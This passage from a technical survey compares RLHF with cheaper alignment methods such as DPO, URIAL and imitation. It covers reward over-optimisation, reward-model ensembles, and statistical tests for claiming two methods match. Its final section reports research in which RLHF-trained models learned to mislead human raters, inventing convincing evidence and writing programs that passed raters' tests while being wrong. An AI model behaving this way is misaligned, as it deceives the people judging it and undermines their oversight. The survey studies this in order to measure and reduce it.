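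A more basic objection is that two policies can have the same KL from the reference model but behave very differently. Suppose the reference model begins half its responses with "Sure" and half with "Certainly". A policy that always begins with "Sure" and is otherwise identical has a KL of 0.69 nats. A second policy behaves exactly like the reference model on 99% of prompts, but on the other 1% it always gives the same harmful 30-token response. If the reference model would give each of those tokens a probability of 10%, the KL is 69 nats on those prompts and 0 on the rest, so the average is again 0.69.

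Gao and colleagues likewise argue that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can transform its behaviour. They conclude that KL is a good measure of progress within one method but should not be used to compare how much optimisation two different methods have applied. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike.

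This weakens the case for judging methods at equal KL, but whole curves are still useful. Each method's peak has the same height whatever the horizontal axis, so researchers can still compare the best result each method achieves. They should choose the stopping point, like other settings, on separate prompts.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it may still be prone to over-optimisation. The DPO paper reported that DPO's win rate on dialogue fell slightly late in training and left open whether over-optimisation was the cause.

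Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method that stops learning from a pair once the preferred response leads by a set margin. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with each method at seven values of $\beta$, giving 63 combinations. The models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates generally rose and then fell as KL increased. With a weak constraint, models often did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. A researcher who trains DPO on the whole dataset and tests only the final checkpoint may therefore be testing a model well past its peak.

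The smallest model moved furthest from the reference model for a given $\beta$ and began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Small experiments may therefore make these methods look more fragile than they are at larger scale.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results when the GPT-4 win rate replaced the gold score. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so the fit doesn't show that DPO works like reinforcement learning.

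This probably happens because the DPO loss doesn't limit the probability of responses nobody has compared, as in the three-response example. Conflicting labels make this worse. If one person prefers the first response to the second and another person prefers the second, the DPO loss is lowest for any policy that changes both probabilities by the same factor relative to the reference model, including policies that hardly ever give either response.

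Watching the training loss doesn't help detect a drop in quality. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's win rate and either its loss or its accuracy at ranking the labelled pairs. They also tried a correction that discourages long responses, but the models still over-optimised.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) also reports a rise and fall for methods of this type, with similar peaks at similar KL for different loss functions. This could still be consistent with IPO's better results, since IPO moved less far from the reference model at the same $\beta$ and may have stopped earlier on a similar curve.

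If every method over-optimises, the useful comparison is the peak quality each one reaches before quality falls. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of IPO with the same loss. The offline version learned from a fixed set of labelled response pairs. The online version kept generating new pairs, and a preference model trained on that same fixed set labelled them. A separate gold preference model evaluated the results on four datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations.

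Performance rose and then fell with both online and offline training on all four datasets. Online training generally did better at equal KL and peaked higher on every dataset, with the largest leads on summaries and helpfulness. It did so even though the design favoured offline training, since the researchers pooled results from many offline settings but used one fixed group of settings for online training. Larger policies didn't close the gap. The range of responses in the offline data, which coverage theory would suggest as the cause, didn't convincingly explain it either.

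The study had no PPO runs, but it supports the idea that part of full RLHF's advantage comes from learning on the policy's own responses. It doesn't show whether that advantage justifies the extra compute that online training needs, because Tang and colleagues deliberately used KL as the budget and did not compare compute. For a developer choosing a cheaper method, a plot of quality against compute would be at least as useful as one against KL.

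In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in a newer model, Llama 3.2 3B, even with several methods designed to prevent it. With a weak constraint ($\beta = 0.01$), DPO and most of the earlier fixes peaked after training on 30% to 40% of the data. χ-PO, an earlier fix that penalises leaving the reference model more strongly, did not over-optimise.

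Their fix multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that depends on how likely the current policy is to write the two responses, compared with the reference model. As training pushes the policy away from the responses in the training data, the weights shrink and learning slows. The policy then settled at a $d$ of about 5.5, or 30 nats, and kept its win rate. This gives some of the benefit of online training without the compute needed to generate new responses.

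The same study shows how much the scorer can affect a comparison of these fixes. The win rates below are against the preferred responses in Anthropic's dialogue data.

| Method | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| DPO with a length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% |
| DPO with importance sampling | 84.6% | 74.0% |

The length penalty raised DPO's score by 2 points with the reward model but lowered it by 13 points with GPT-4. The penalty may have removed useful content that the reward model's score did not reflect, or GPT-4 may have been biased towards longer responses, as model judges often are. Importance sampling ranked first with both scorers, so the evidence for it is stronger.

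### Training against several reward models

Developers can also make full RLHF more resistant to this problem. Coste and colleagues repeated the gold reward model experiment with open models, but trained five proxy reward models instead of one, using the same data and different random seeds. In some experiments, they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four proxies give a response 1 point and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give another response 1.5. The first response has the higher average, 2.0. But its lowest score is 1, and its variance is 4, so subtracting half the variance leaves it with 0. The second response keeps its 1.5 under all three rules. Averaging therefore lets a policy exploit one faulty proxy, and the other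 two rules make this much harder.

The experimental results were consistent with this. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, neither of the cautious rules led to over-optimisation, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single proxy and noisy labels, PPO needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered its final gold score.

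With noisy labels, ensembles raised best-of-n's final gold score by about 75% over the average single proxy, but the variance rule's win rate over the single proxies was only 58% for best-of-n and 63% for PPO. The researchers measured the 75% gain at the end of the run, after the single proxies had passed their peak. The gain would have been smaller against a single proxy stopped at its best point.

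Yang and colleagues instead estimated how uncertain a single reward model was about each response, and lowered the score when uncertainty was high. This reduced over-optimisation in best-of-n, and combining it with an ensemble worked better still. They also cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that a policy can over-optimise every member of an ensemble at once. If all the members share a bias towards length, for example, neither the lowest score nor the variance will show that a response is padded.

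Ensembles add less to the cost of RLHF than it may seem, because developers can fine-tune all the members from one pretrained model. Most comparisons with cheaper methods still use a PPO baseline with one reward model. If that baseline has over-optimised, a cheaper method can match it and still fall short of what PPO would achieve with an ensemble, a small KL penalty or an earlier stop.

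## How much data it takes to call two methods equal

Even with a win rate they trust, researchers must decide how close to 50% it has to be to count as a match. Many papers test whether the win rate differs significantly from 50% and claim a match if it doesn't. This makes a match easier to claim with fewer prompts, because a smaller test is less likely to detect a difference.

### When a test finds no difference

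If a cheaper method's true win rate against full RLHF is 45%, more than 80% of studies with 100 prompts and no ties would miss the difference. The measured win rate has a standard error of 5 points, so it must fall below about 40% or rise above about 60% to differ significantly from an even split. The RLAIF study's 50% and 52% win rates against RLHF were also not statistically significant, and without confidence intervals readers can't tell how large a difference remains possible.

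*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) suggests how often this problem arises. It examines models that developers had shrunk by storing their weights with less precision, where claims of "negligible" loss are common. In 1,398 comparisons between older compressed models and their originals, only 4.9% were precise enough to show that accuracy had changed by less than 2 points. Another 26.5% showed a significant difference, and about 69% showed neither.

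Large studies can have the opposite problem, finding statistically significant differences too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found significant differences between the languages for four of the 12 models. The largest was 4.8 points, well within the 10-point tolerance its designers had chosen.

### Testing for a match directly

A better test starts with an equivalence margin $m$, the largest difference that will still count as a match, which researchers fix before they see the results. A non-inferiority test then assumes that the cheaper method is worse by at least the margin, and asks whether the data rule this out. If $w$ is the cheaper method's true win rate against RLHF, the hypotheses are

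$$H_0: w \le 0.5 - m \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: w > 0.5 - m$$

With a 5-point margin and a 5% risk of error, the cheaper method passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for its win rate is above 45%. A 90% interval leaves 5% at each end, and only the lower end matters here. A small study produces a wide interval, so the method will usually fail, and researchers no longer benefit from collecting too little data.

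An equivalence test also requires the win rate to be below $0.5+m$. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST), one for each bound, and both must succeed. With a 5-point margin, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between 45% and 55%.

A non-inferiority test is usually the right one for a cheaper method, because there is no need to rule out that the method is better than RLHF. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) recommends it for a candidate model with some other advantage, such as lower cost. An equivalence test suits the stronger claim that the choice of method makes no difference to quality.

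The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is stricter. It uses 95% intervals, which reduce the risk of a false claim to 2.5%. The wider interval can change the result. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared a small model trained by reinforcement learning with GPT-4o mini, using ratings on a five-point scale and an equivalence margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference ran from +0.002 to +0.229, so the models passed as equivalent even though the interval excluded zero. A 95% interval would run from about −0.02 to just over +0.25, so they would narrowly fail.

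### How to justify a margin

The margin should reflect what matters to the people choosing between the methods. *Superiority and non-inferiority*, a paper on clinical trials, argues that this margin is the same as the smallest improvement worth detecting in an ordinary trial. By that reasoning, researchers who would call a 53% win rate an improvement can't also call a 47% win rate a match.

Medicine also limits the margin to stop useless drugs from passing. If the standard drug is only slightly better than a placebo, a wide margin would let the placebo count as non-inferior. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* therefore advises setting the margin below the lower 95% confidence limit of the standard drug's benefit over placebo. YHEC (2021), a health economics consultancy, describes margins that preserve a chosen fraction of that benefit.

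In a comparison with RLHF, the SFT model can serve as the placebo. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a win rate $w$, $\log\frac{w}{1-w}$, add across comparisons, unlike win rates themselves. We can therefore calculate how much of RLHF's gain over the SFT model a method keeps if it only just meets a 5-point margin.

| RLHF's win rate against SFT | Share of the gain kept by a method that wins 45% against RLHF |
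|---|---|
| 73% | 80% |
| 61% | 55% |
| 55% | 0% |

The first two rows use the RLAIF study's summarization results, before and after adjusting for length. A 5-point margin looks reasonable in the first row, but in the second it would allow the cheaper method to lose almost half of RLHF's benefit. In the last row, the SFT model would score exactly at the margin. A fixed margin is therefore too generous when the RLHF baseline is weak.

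Researchers in other fields often justify a margin by comparing it with differences they already know. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a margin of 5 points because the gaps between its groups of models were 30 to 48 points, and also reported results for margins of 3 and 7. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because annotators typically disagree by more than that. This second argument is weaker because averaging over many texts can reveal a meaningful difference much smaller than annotators' disagreement about a single text.

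Researchers have to choose the margin in advance because it can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models by their prediction loss. All ten pairs counted as equivalent at a margin of 0.03, but only five did at 0.02. A margin calculated from the results is still informative if read as what *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls an exclusion bound. It shows how large a difference the data rule out, but not whether smaller differences matter. In one of that paper's tests, with 33 observations, the bound was 0.427 standard deviations, and the paper treats the result as inconclusive.

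Few developers of compressed models state in advance the numerical margin within which they will call two models equivalent. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found no margin stated in advance for any of them.

### How many prompts a test needs

If every comparison has a winner and the true win rate is 50%, the number of prompts needed is

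$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{\text{power}})^2 \times 0.25}{m^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the 5% risk of a false claim at each end, so $z_{1-\alpha}=1.645$. For a non-inferiority test with an 80% chance of success, $z_{\text{power}} = z_{1-\beta} = 0.842$, where $\beta$ is the 20% chance of failure. An equivalence test can fail at either end, so the 20% is split into 10% for each end, and $z_{\text{power}} = z_{1-\beta/2} = 1.282$.

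| Margin | Prompts for non-inferiority | Prompts for equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 155 | 215 |
| 5 points | 619 | 857 |
| 3 points | 1,718 | 2,379 |
| 2 points | 3,865 | 5,353 |
| 1 point | 15,457 | 21,410 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. With a 5-point margin, AlpacaEval's 805 prompts would be enough for a non-inferiority test but not for an equivalence test. At the RLAIF study's estimate of $0.67 per human label, 619 labels would cost about $415 and 5,353 about $3,590, which many teams can afford.

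The number of prompts needed depends heavily on the cheaper method's true win rate. If that rate is 48%, it is only 3 points above the lower limit of 45%, and a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin needs about 1,700 prompts. If it is 52%, about 315 are enough.

Singh's toolkit calculates sample sizes for equivalence tests with $z_{1-\beta}$, the value that suits non-inferiority. When two methods are truly equal, the resulting samples give an equivalence test only a 60% chance of confirming it, not the stated 80%, though they don't make false claims of equivalence more likely. Singh calculates that it would take 2,730 maths problems to show that two compression methods are within 2 points of each other. With $z_{1-\beta/2}$, it would take 3,781. Other guides use the same shortcut, including *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*.

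### Judge error makes a match easier to claim

These sample sizes assume that the judge makes no mistakes. A judge's random errors pull the win rate towards 50%, as human raters' errors do. If the judge is right 70% of the time, regardless of which method's response is better, a true win rate of 60% becomes 54%, and every distance from 50% shrinks to 40% of its true size. A method with a true win rate of 45%, exactly at the limit of a 5-point margin, will appear to win 48%. Researchers who ignore this and run the non-inferiority test with 619 prompts will wrongly pass this method about 44% of the time instead of 5%.

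To keep the error rate at 5%, researchers would also have to shrink the margin from 5 points to 2, which raises the number of prompts needed from 619 to 3,865. The 2025 ranking of seventeen algorithms used a judge about this accurate and only 200 prompts. With that many prompts, even without ties, a 90% interval extends about 6 points on either side of the measured win rate, which corresponds to almost 15 points on either side of the estimated true win rate.

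Random judge error makes researchers less likely to claim an improvement in an ordinary test for a difference, but more likely to claim success in a test for a match. The European Medicines Agency warns of this problem in terms of assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to detect a difference that exists. It considers a three-group trial that includes a placebo group the best design scientifically, though often hard to justify ethically. Researchers who compare language models don't have this ethical problem and can include the SFT model in place of a placebo, as in the RLAIF study. But a clear win over SFT shows only that the judge can detect a large difference, so researchers still need to measure the judge's error rate.

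### Correcting the win rate with human labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct a judge's results with a smaller set of human labels. For a comparison of two methods, let $q_1$ be the share of the cheaper method's true wins that the judge recognises, and $q_0$ the share of RLHF's true wins that it recognises. If the judge reports a win rate of $\hat p$ for the cheaper method, the corrected win rate is

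$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

With $\hat p = 0.54$ and $q_0 = q_1 = 0.7$, this gives $0.24/0.4 = 60\%$, the true value in the earlier example. The formula works only if $q_0 + q_1 > 1$, meaning the judge does better than guessing.

In practice, researchers estimate $q_1$ from $m_1$ comparisons that people say the cheaper method won, and $q_0$ from $m_0$ that they say RLHF won. The confidence interval has to reflect uncertainty in these estimates as well as in the $n$ test comparisons:

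$$\hat\theta \pm \frac{z}{q_0+q_1-1}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\hat\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\hat\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

For a 95% interval, $z$ is 1.96. Lee, Zeng and colleagues also add small adjustments that make the interval more accurate when there are few labels.

More judge comparisons shrink only the first term under the square root. On Chatbot Arena votes, the method reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models tested, but the corrected 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. An equivalence test with a 5-point margin needs a 90% interval less than 10 points wide.

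It may therefore be better to have people judge the test comparisons directly. When the win rate is near 50%, the judge must be right more than about 85% of the time for the correction to give a more precise result than the same number of human labels alone. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

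A simpler correction is to have people label a random sample of the test comparisons, subtract the judge's win rate on that sample from theirs, and add the result to the judge's overall win rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues point out that this correction is biased if the labelled comparisons have a different true win rate from the test, as they may if they come from an older dataset. Drawing the sample at random from the test itself avoids this problem. The table shows how many human labels each approach needs for a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin, assuming unlimited judge comparisons and a true win rate of 50%.

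| Judge's accuracy | Correction by error rates | Correction by difference | People only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3,246 | 742 | 619 |
| 90% | 348 | 248 | 619 |

The error-rate correction assumes that the human labels are right and that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in the test as in the labelled data. It can account for a judge that favours one method, because $q_0$ and $q_1$ can differ, but researchers must measure these rates on the two methods they are comparing. If they reuse rates from other models, the correction can make the result worse.

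For example, suppose a judge had $q_0=q_1=0.7$ on earlier models but favours the cheaper method's longer responses, so that $q_1$ is now 0.75 and $q_0$ is 0.65. If the cheaper method really wins 45% of the time, its measured win rate will be 53%. Correcting this with the old rates gives 57.5%, which is further from the truth, while the new rates give the correct 45%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group and combining the results.

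### Ties

Researchers can leave ties out of a win rate or count each as half a win, and the choice can change which method ranks higher. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) introduced PARED, which learns a reward from example responses instead of human preferences. The paper compared PARED with reinforcement learning on a direct reward, the average of another model's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. Both methods started from the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a judge compared each trained model's responses with the starting model's.

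| Method | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties | Win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reward | 404 | 154 | 242 | 72.4% | 65.6% |
| PARED | 439 | 170 | 191 | 72.1% | 66.8% |

The direct reward is slightly ahead without ties, and PARED is slightly ahead with them. Both gaps are too small to show which method is better, but a paper that reported only one column could name either method the winner.

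If $t$ is the share of ties, the two win rates are related by

$$w_{\text{ties as half}} - 0.5 = (1-t)\,(w_{\text{without ties}} - 0.5)$$

With 30% ties, a 5-point margin on a win rate that counts ties as half equals a 7.1-point margin on one that discards them. Counting ties as half makes the measured win rate less variable, so a test needs fewer prompts. For example, if two methods are equally good and tie on 40% of prompts, a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin needs 371 prompts when ties count as half. If researchers discard ties and keep the 5-point margin, they need about 1,032 prompts to get 619 comparisons with a winner.

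The same data can therefore pass one test and fail the other. A Gemma model that Wiliński and colleagues trained with DPO had 138 wins, 155 losses and 507 ties against its starting model. If each tie counts as half a win, the win rate is 48.9% and the 90% interval runs from about 47% to 51%, which is within 5 points of 50%. If ties are excluded, the win rate is 47.1% and the interval runs from about 42% to 52%, which extends beyond that margin.

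Counting ties as half makes sense if users have no preference, because the methods then differ on fewer prompts. But in this study the judge saw each pair in both orders, and any pair on which its two verdicts disagreed counted as a tie, so some ties may reflect the judge's inconsistency rather than equal quality. Researchers should decide how to count ties when they set the margin, and publish all three counts.

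### Comparing methods through a shared opponent

The two Qwen models were never compared directly, so their similar scores are weak evidence of a match, as with the two policies in the RLAIF study's side experiment. Wiliński and colleagues give the same warning, and their Gemma experiments provide another example. An SFT model won 50.1% of comparisons against the original Gemma, without ties. Two PARED models, trained from this SFT model at different learning rates, won 61.8% and 61.5% against the original Gemma. Against the SFT model, they won 65.9% and 62.2%. The gap between the two PARED models was therefore 0.3 points against the original Gemma and 3.7 points against the SFT model, although chance could explain the larger gap.

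Even if preferences are consistent, an indirect comparison needs more data. Suppose RLHF wins 10% of comparisons against a strong benchmark opponent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a cheaper method that would win 45% against RLHF should win 8.3% against this opponent. Researchers would have to detect a difference of 1.7 points instead of 5. If the two measurements are independent, a non-inferiority test would need about 3,400 prompts for each method, while a direct comparison would need 619. Using the same prompts for both methods may reduce this number, but AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts.

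Judges' preferences can also be inconsistent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) checked whether a judge that preferred model A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. GPT-4 Turbo broke this rule on 4.0% of AlpacaEval prompts when the three models clearly differed in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5 Turbo broke it on 21% to 23% of prompts, however close the models were. GPT-4 Turbo was thus least consistent when the models were similar in quality, as they are likely to be in a test of whether two methods match.

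These inconsistencies mostly averaged out over many prompts. Among 20 models, Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no complete cycles in the overall win rates when the judge saw each pair in both orders. But the sizes of the wins were inconsistent enough that changing the opponent changed the ranking. Comparing every pair of models and combining the results with a Bradley-Terry model raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. This is a sensible way to rank many methods, but testing one cheaper method against RLHF doesn't require it.

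### Repeated prompts, training runs and tests

The sample sizes above also assume that every comparison is independent. If researchers draw several responses to each prompt, or ask several people about the same pair, the results will tend to agree. Hong and colleagues show that ignoring such clusters can make confidence intervals much too narrow. For clusters of equal size, Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the factor by which the sample has to grow:

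$$D = 1 + (b-1)\rho$$

Here $b$ is the number of comparisons per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With five comparisons per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, $D$ is 2.2, so a test that would need 619 independent comparisons needs 1,361, or about 273 prompts with five comparisons each. Extra responses help when prompts are scarce, but new prompts add more information per judgment. Hong and colleagues recommend calculating the error from the variation between clusters, which here are prompts, so the results for each prompt are added up first.

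Testing on more prompts gives a more precise win rate for the two models compared, but it doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. A claim about methods has to hold when someone trains new models. Singh compared two compression methods on eight combinations of model and benchmark, using five random samples of the text that both methods use to set their compression. In five of the eight combinations, changing the sample reversed which method did better. The PARED study acknowledges that its intervals leave out variation between training runs.

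Suppose the true win rate varies between pairs of training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one pair, a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin can't reach an 80% chance of success, however many prompts it uses. Three pairs would need about 800 prompts each, and five would need about 223 each, with different prompts for each pair. These numbers assume that researchers know the standard deviation. If they have to estimate it from a few runs, they will need more data.

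Testing many methods can produce false matches by chance, as well as false improvements. *NOLLI* applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. For ten methods, a simple correction lowers the threshold from 5% to 0.5%, and a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin then needs 1,168 prompts per method instead of 619. The correction must apply to tests for a match. The study of 19 DPO variants used a stricter threshold for finding differences, which guarded against false improvements but would also have made it easier to describe a variant as no different from DPO.

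Researchers don't need this correction if their claim requires a method to pass every test, such as matching RLHF on all five datasets. They would then make a false claim only if the tests were wrong on every dataset where the method falls short, so the risk stays at or below 5%. But the claim is harder to establish. If a method truly matches RLHF on all five datasets, and each test independently has an 80% chance of showing it, the method will pass all five tests only 33% of the time.

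## What equal win rates can hide

A non-inferiority test can show that two models' win rates match to within a few points, but not that the models are equally accurate or safe, because raters judge only what they can see in a response, and only on the prompts in the test. Since 2023, researchers have documented several cases of a model pleasing its judges but doing badly on another measure. Sometimes the cheaper method looked better than it was, and sometimes the RLHF model did.

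### Imitating ChatGPT's style

In early 2023, many teams fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's responses, which is SFT with a stronger model writing the demonstrations. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested this approach on models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, using up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared these models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which.

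The workers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Like LIMA's figures, this percentage includes ties, but it was still much higher than the researchers had expected. They then tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with known answers.

| Training data | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
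| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on broad conversations widened the 13B model's gap with ChatGPT from 11 points to 16, while training on similar questions narrowed it to 4. Broad imitation also did not improve on the base model's performance on general exam questions or coding.

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation model 81%, close to the 83% for a second response from ChatGPT. The share of responses with an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the base model to 98% for that imitation model. In one example, the imitation model explained a point about reinforcement learning with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the explanation was completely wrong.

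Only questions with known answers revealed this gap, and the preference test was unlikely to reveal it. Gudibande and colleagues had removed coding prompts because crowd workers couldn't check the answers reliably, and on the remaining prompts, workers without expert knowledge could miss factual errors. Using a model as the judge would not have helped, because GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

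Gudibande and colleagues attribute most of the gap to ChatGPT's stronger pretrained model, so the study doesn't show that RLHF taught ChatGPT its facts. They also warn that ChatGPT may have seen some of the test questions in training. Developers kept using imitation after the study, and Meta's on-device model and DeepSeek-V4 both learned partly from their developers' own models. This is consistent with the 2023 results, where imitation worked well for skills the training data covered.

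### Three examples in the prompt

An even cheaper method is to put instructions in the prompt and leave the base model unchanged. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced URIAL, a prompt of about 1,000 tokens with a set of rules and three example answers in the style of an assistant. GPT-4 scored responses to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as helpfulness and factuality, and ChatGPT scored safety on 200 harmful prompts. With Llama 2 70B as the base model, URIAL averaged 4.74 and Meta's RLHF version averaged 4.67. With the 7-billion-parameter model, RLHF led by 4.47 to 4.33. Both methods started from the same pretrained model, so this comparison was much fairer than the one with ChatGPT.

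Lin and colleagues' explanation is that alignment training mainly teaches a style. They reached this conclusion by taking responses from the aligned models and checking, token by token, what the base model would have written next. The base model's first choice was the same token at 77.7% of positions, and the aligned model's token was among its top three at 92.2%. Most of the other positions held stylistic words.

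The token counts are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem, because at each position the base model was continuing text that the aligned model had already written. After "I'm sorry, but I can't help with", even a base model will probably continue the refusal. Nearly every position then counts as unchanged, although the first few words decided the outcome. Alignment training had made words such as "sorry" and "cannot" much more likely.

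*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores the answers to each question and its follow-up from 1 to 10. The paper compared URIAL with the developers' own tuned versions of each model.

| Base model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: tuned | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: tuned |
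|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned version on first answers only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, which were both in the original study. It lost with every newer or stronger model, and by much more on follow-ups than on first answers. A test of single questions on Llama 2 70B would have shown neither the losses on other models nor the weaker follow-up answers.

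The weakness on follow-ups is partly fixable, because URIAL's examples each contain only one question and one answer. When Zhao and colleagues added two-turn examples, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.71, more than halfway to the tuned model's 7.73. Adding many more examples helped less, and the gains levelled off after 10 to 30. When they fine-tuned models on the same high-quality examples they had put in the prompt, first answers were about as good as with prompting, but follow-up answers were clearly better.

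Some of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings, which were a temperature of 0 and a repetition penalty. With these settings, the Mistral 7B v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on first answers without examples and 7.00 with URIAL. At a temperature of 1, URIAL's answers could become much worse, while the tuned model's scores hardly changed. As with DPO and PPO on summaries, the temperature can therefore determine how close two methods look.

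Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, refined the approach with a method called PICA. It uses the example answers only while the model writes its first ten tokens, then removes them and steers the rest of the response with internal activations saved from that stage. On Llama 2 13B, PICA had a length-controlled win rate of 62.8% against an older OpenAI model, compared with 55.3% for the RLHF version. When people compared the two directly, they preferred PICA 34.6% of the time and RLHF 21.3%, with 44.1% ties. Counting each tie as half a win, PICA's win rate was 56.7%.

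By the usual standard, that result is better than a match. But a GPT-4 judge scored the RLHF model higher for clarity (4.94 against 4.66), depth and engagement, and PICA higher for helpfulness and factuality. RLHF also did better on safety, slightly at this size and by a wide margin with a smaller model. Lin and colleagues themselves advise against replacing training with URIAL everywhere, and say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need training. Pan and colleagues repeat the claim that URIAL can match tuned models, but warn that prompting methods generalise poorly because they depend on a few examples or hand-written instructions.

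### Errors that raters miss

The cheaper model in the imitation study looked better than it was. An RLHF model can too, because RLHF trains it to produce whatever people approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people approved of a model's answers, and how often those answers were right, before and after PPO.

In one task, the model answered questions about long passages by choosing one of two possible answers and arguing for it. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The researchers used two reward models for this task, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a specific one trained on people's judgments of such arguments. The other task was programming. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests. Each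 experiment used 250 questions.

| Experiment | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After the model was trained with the specific reward model, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so an easier set of questions can't explain the rise. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In one programming example, a wrong program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

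For example, suppose raters approve 70% of correct answers from either model and 70% of the RLHF model's wrong answers, but only 45% of the cheaper model's wrong answers. If the RLHF model is right half the time, raters approve 70% of its answers. If the cheaper model is right 70% of the time, its approval rate is $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.45=62.5\%$, so it appears to be worse. It would have to be right every time to match the RLHF model's approval rate.

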